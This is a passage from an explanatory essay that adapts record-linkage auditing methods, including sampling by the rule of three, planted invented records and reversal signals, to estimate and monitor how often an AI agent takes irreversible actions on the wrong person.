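Shipsey and Edwards describe 306,085 pairs that two matching methods both accepted during ONS's preparations. About 4,000 of these were missing from a trusted list of matches, so clerks checked 500 of the missing pairs and found no false matches. By the rule of three, up to 0.6 percent of the 4,000, or 24 pairs, could still have been false. That would be 0.008 percent of all 306,085 pairs, so accepting them all without review was reasonable if the matches on the trusted list were correct.

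An operator needs about 30,000 error-free checks to show that an irreversible action goes wrong less than once in 10,000 times. If one check finds an error, the operator needs about 47,000 in total. At 1,000 such actions a month, even 30,000 checks would take two and a half years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

A separate safeguard makes a low target error rate easier to test. Suppose the user must type the recipient's surname before the agent sends a contract. The operator checks 300 of the agent's choices and finds none wrong, then tests the safeguard on 300 deliberately wrong choices, and it stops them all. Each failure rate is then probably below 1 percent, so a contract should go to the wrong person less than once in 10,000 times. This takes 600 checks instead of 30,000, although the overall confidence is nearer 90 percent than 95. The estimate holds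 only if the deliberate mistakes are as hard to notice as the agent's real ones.

### Reversals, corrections and impossible results

Between audits, the operator can watch for signs of mistakes that appear in the logs. A user who withdraws an invitation to one Alex and immediately invites another has probably corrected a mistake, much like the hospitals' retract-and-reorder events. Such signals are cheap to collect, but each has a bias:

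- *Quick reversals* miss mistakes that the user didn't notice or couldn't undo, and they include changes of mind.
- *User corrections* come mostly from attentive users. A stranger whose flight the agent cancelled may not even know that an agent was involved.
- *Impossible results* reveal only mistakes that contradict something else in the records.

Doidge and colleagues give examples of the last kind from linked hospital records, in which people seemed to have been born twice or admitted to hospital after death. An agent's operator could look for contracts sent to people whose companies aren't parties to them. Doidge and colleagues warn that impossible links are usually a small share of all false links, since most false links look plausible.

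An audit can show how many errors a signal such as user reversals misses. If users had reversed only a third of the wrong actions that the audit found, the operator can multiply later counts of genuine corrections by three to estimate the total number of wrong actions. This estimate becomes unreliable if users' habits change, because a fall in reversals could mean that the agent is making fewer mistakes or that users have stopped checking its work.

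### Planted collisions

Robach and colleagues measured false matches by adding invented records to one of the files, one for every ten real records. They generated the invented records to resemble the real ones. Any link to an invented record must be false, so if a program makes five such links, it has probably made about 50 false links to real records. If it made 2,000 links to real records in total, the estimated share of false links is 2.5 percent.

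Robach and colleagues' estimates were off by about 15 percent of the true rate on average, while estimates from the programs' own probabilities were off by 20 to 200 percent. The method was less reliable in some cases, including very small files. The invented records also slightly changed the behavior being measured, because they made the programs link fewer records. As the researchers added more of them to one set of files, one program's share of false links fell from 27 to 23 percent, but the share of true matches it found also fell, from 16 to 10 percent.

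An operator can test the agent by adding invented contacts to a copy of the database, with the final action disabled so that no contract goes to an invented person. Adding realistic contacts at random lets the operator estimate how often the agent would confuse people in ordinary use. Adding a second Alex who also worked on the launch shows what the agent does when two people fit the same description. To estimate the everyday error rate from that second test, the operator also needs to know how often this happens in practice. Both tests probably underestimate how often the agent would confuse relatives or close colleagues, unless the invented contacts share details as real ones do.

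Another useful test is to ask the agent for people known to be missing from the records it searches. Doidge and colleagues describe a study that tried to link 1,046 women's records to birth records, although their pregnancies had not ended in a live birth. The program linked 124 of them anyway. An agent that often picks an Alex when the right one isn't in the records should assign a higher probability to "none of these".

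### When to measure again

An audit describes the agent, users and records at the time, and four kinds of change can make it out of date.

- *New records* create more collisions. If a shop doubles its number of customers and their names are as varied as before, about four times as many pairs of customers will share a name.
- *New users* may describe people differently. ONS had built its matching rules on 2011 data, and planned to retune them on the 2021 responses because more people had answered online. It eventually decided that three of its 35 rules for matching people made too many false matches to accept without review.
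- *A new model* may mean something different by a confidence of 0.9, even if it is more accurate overall.
- *A changed lookup* can hide candidates that the agent used to see.

Before putting a changed model or lookup into use, the operator can test it on past requests whose right answers are known, with actions disabled, and adjust the act thresholds if necessary. Past requests are a poor guide for new users or records, so those need fresh checks. Error-free checks no longer count toward the 30,000 once the agent changes.

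Gradual changes are easier to miss, so an operator could recheck the agent about every quarter, which is how often Stats NZ rebuilds the central list in its database. If about one in 100 irreversible actions near the threshold is normally wrong, a sample of 100 will contain five or more mistakes by chance in only about one in 300 audits. An operator who finds five or more should make the agent ask before all such actions while somebody looks for the cause.
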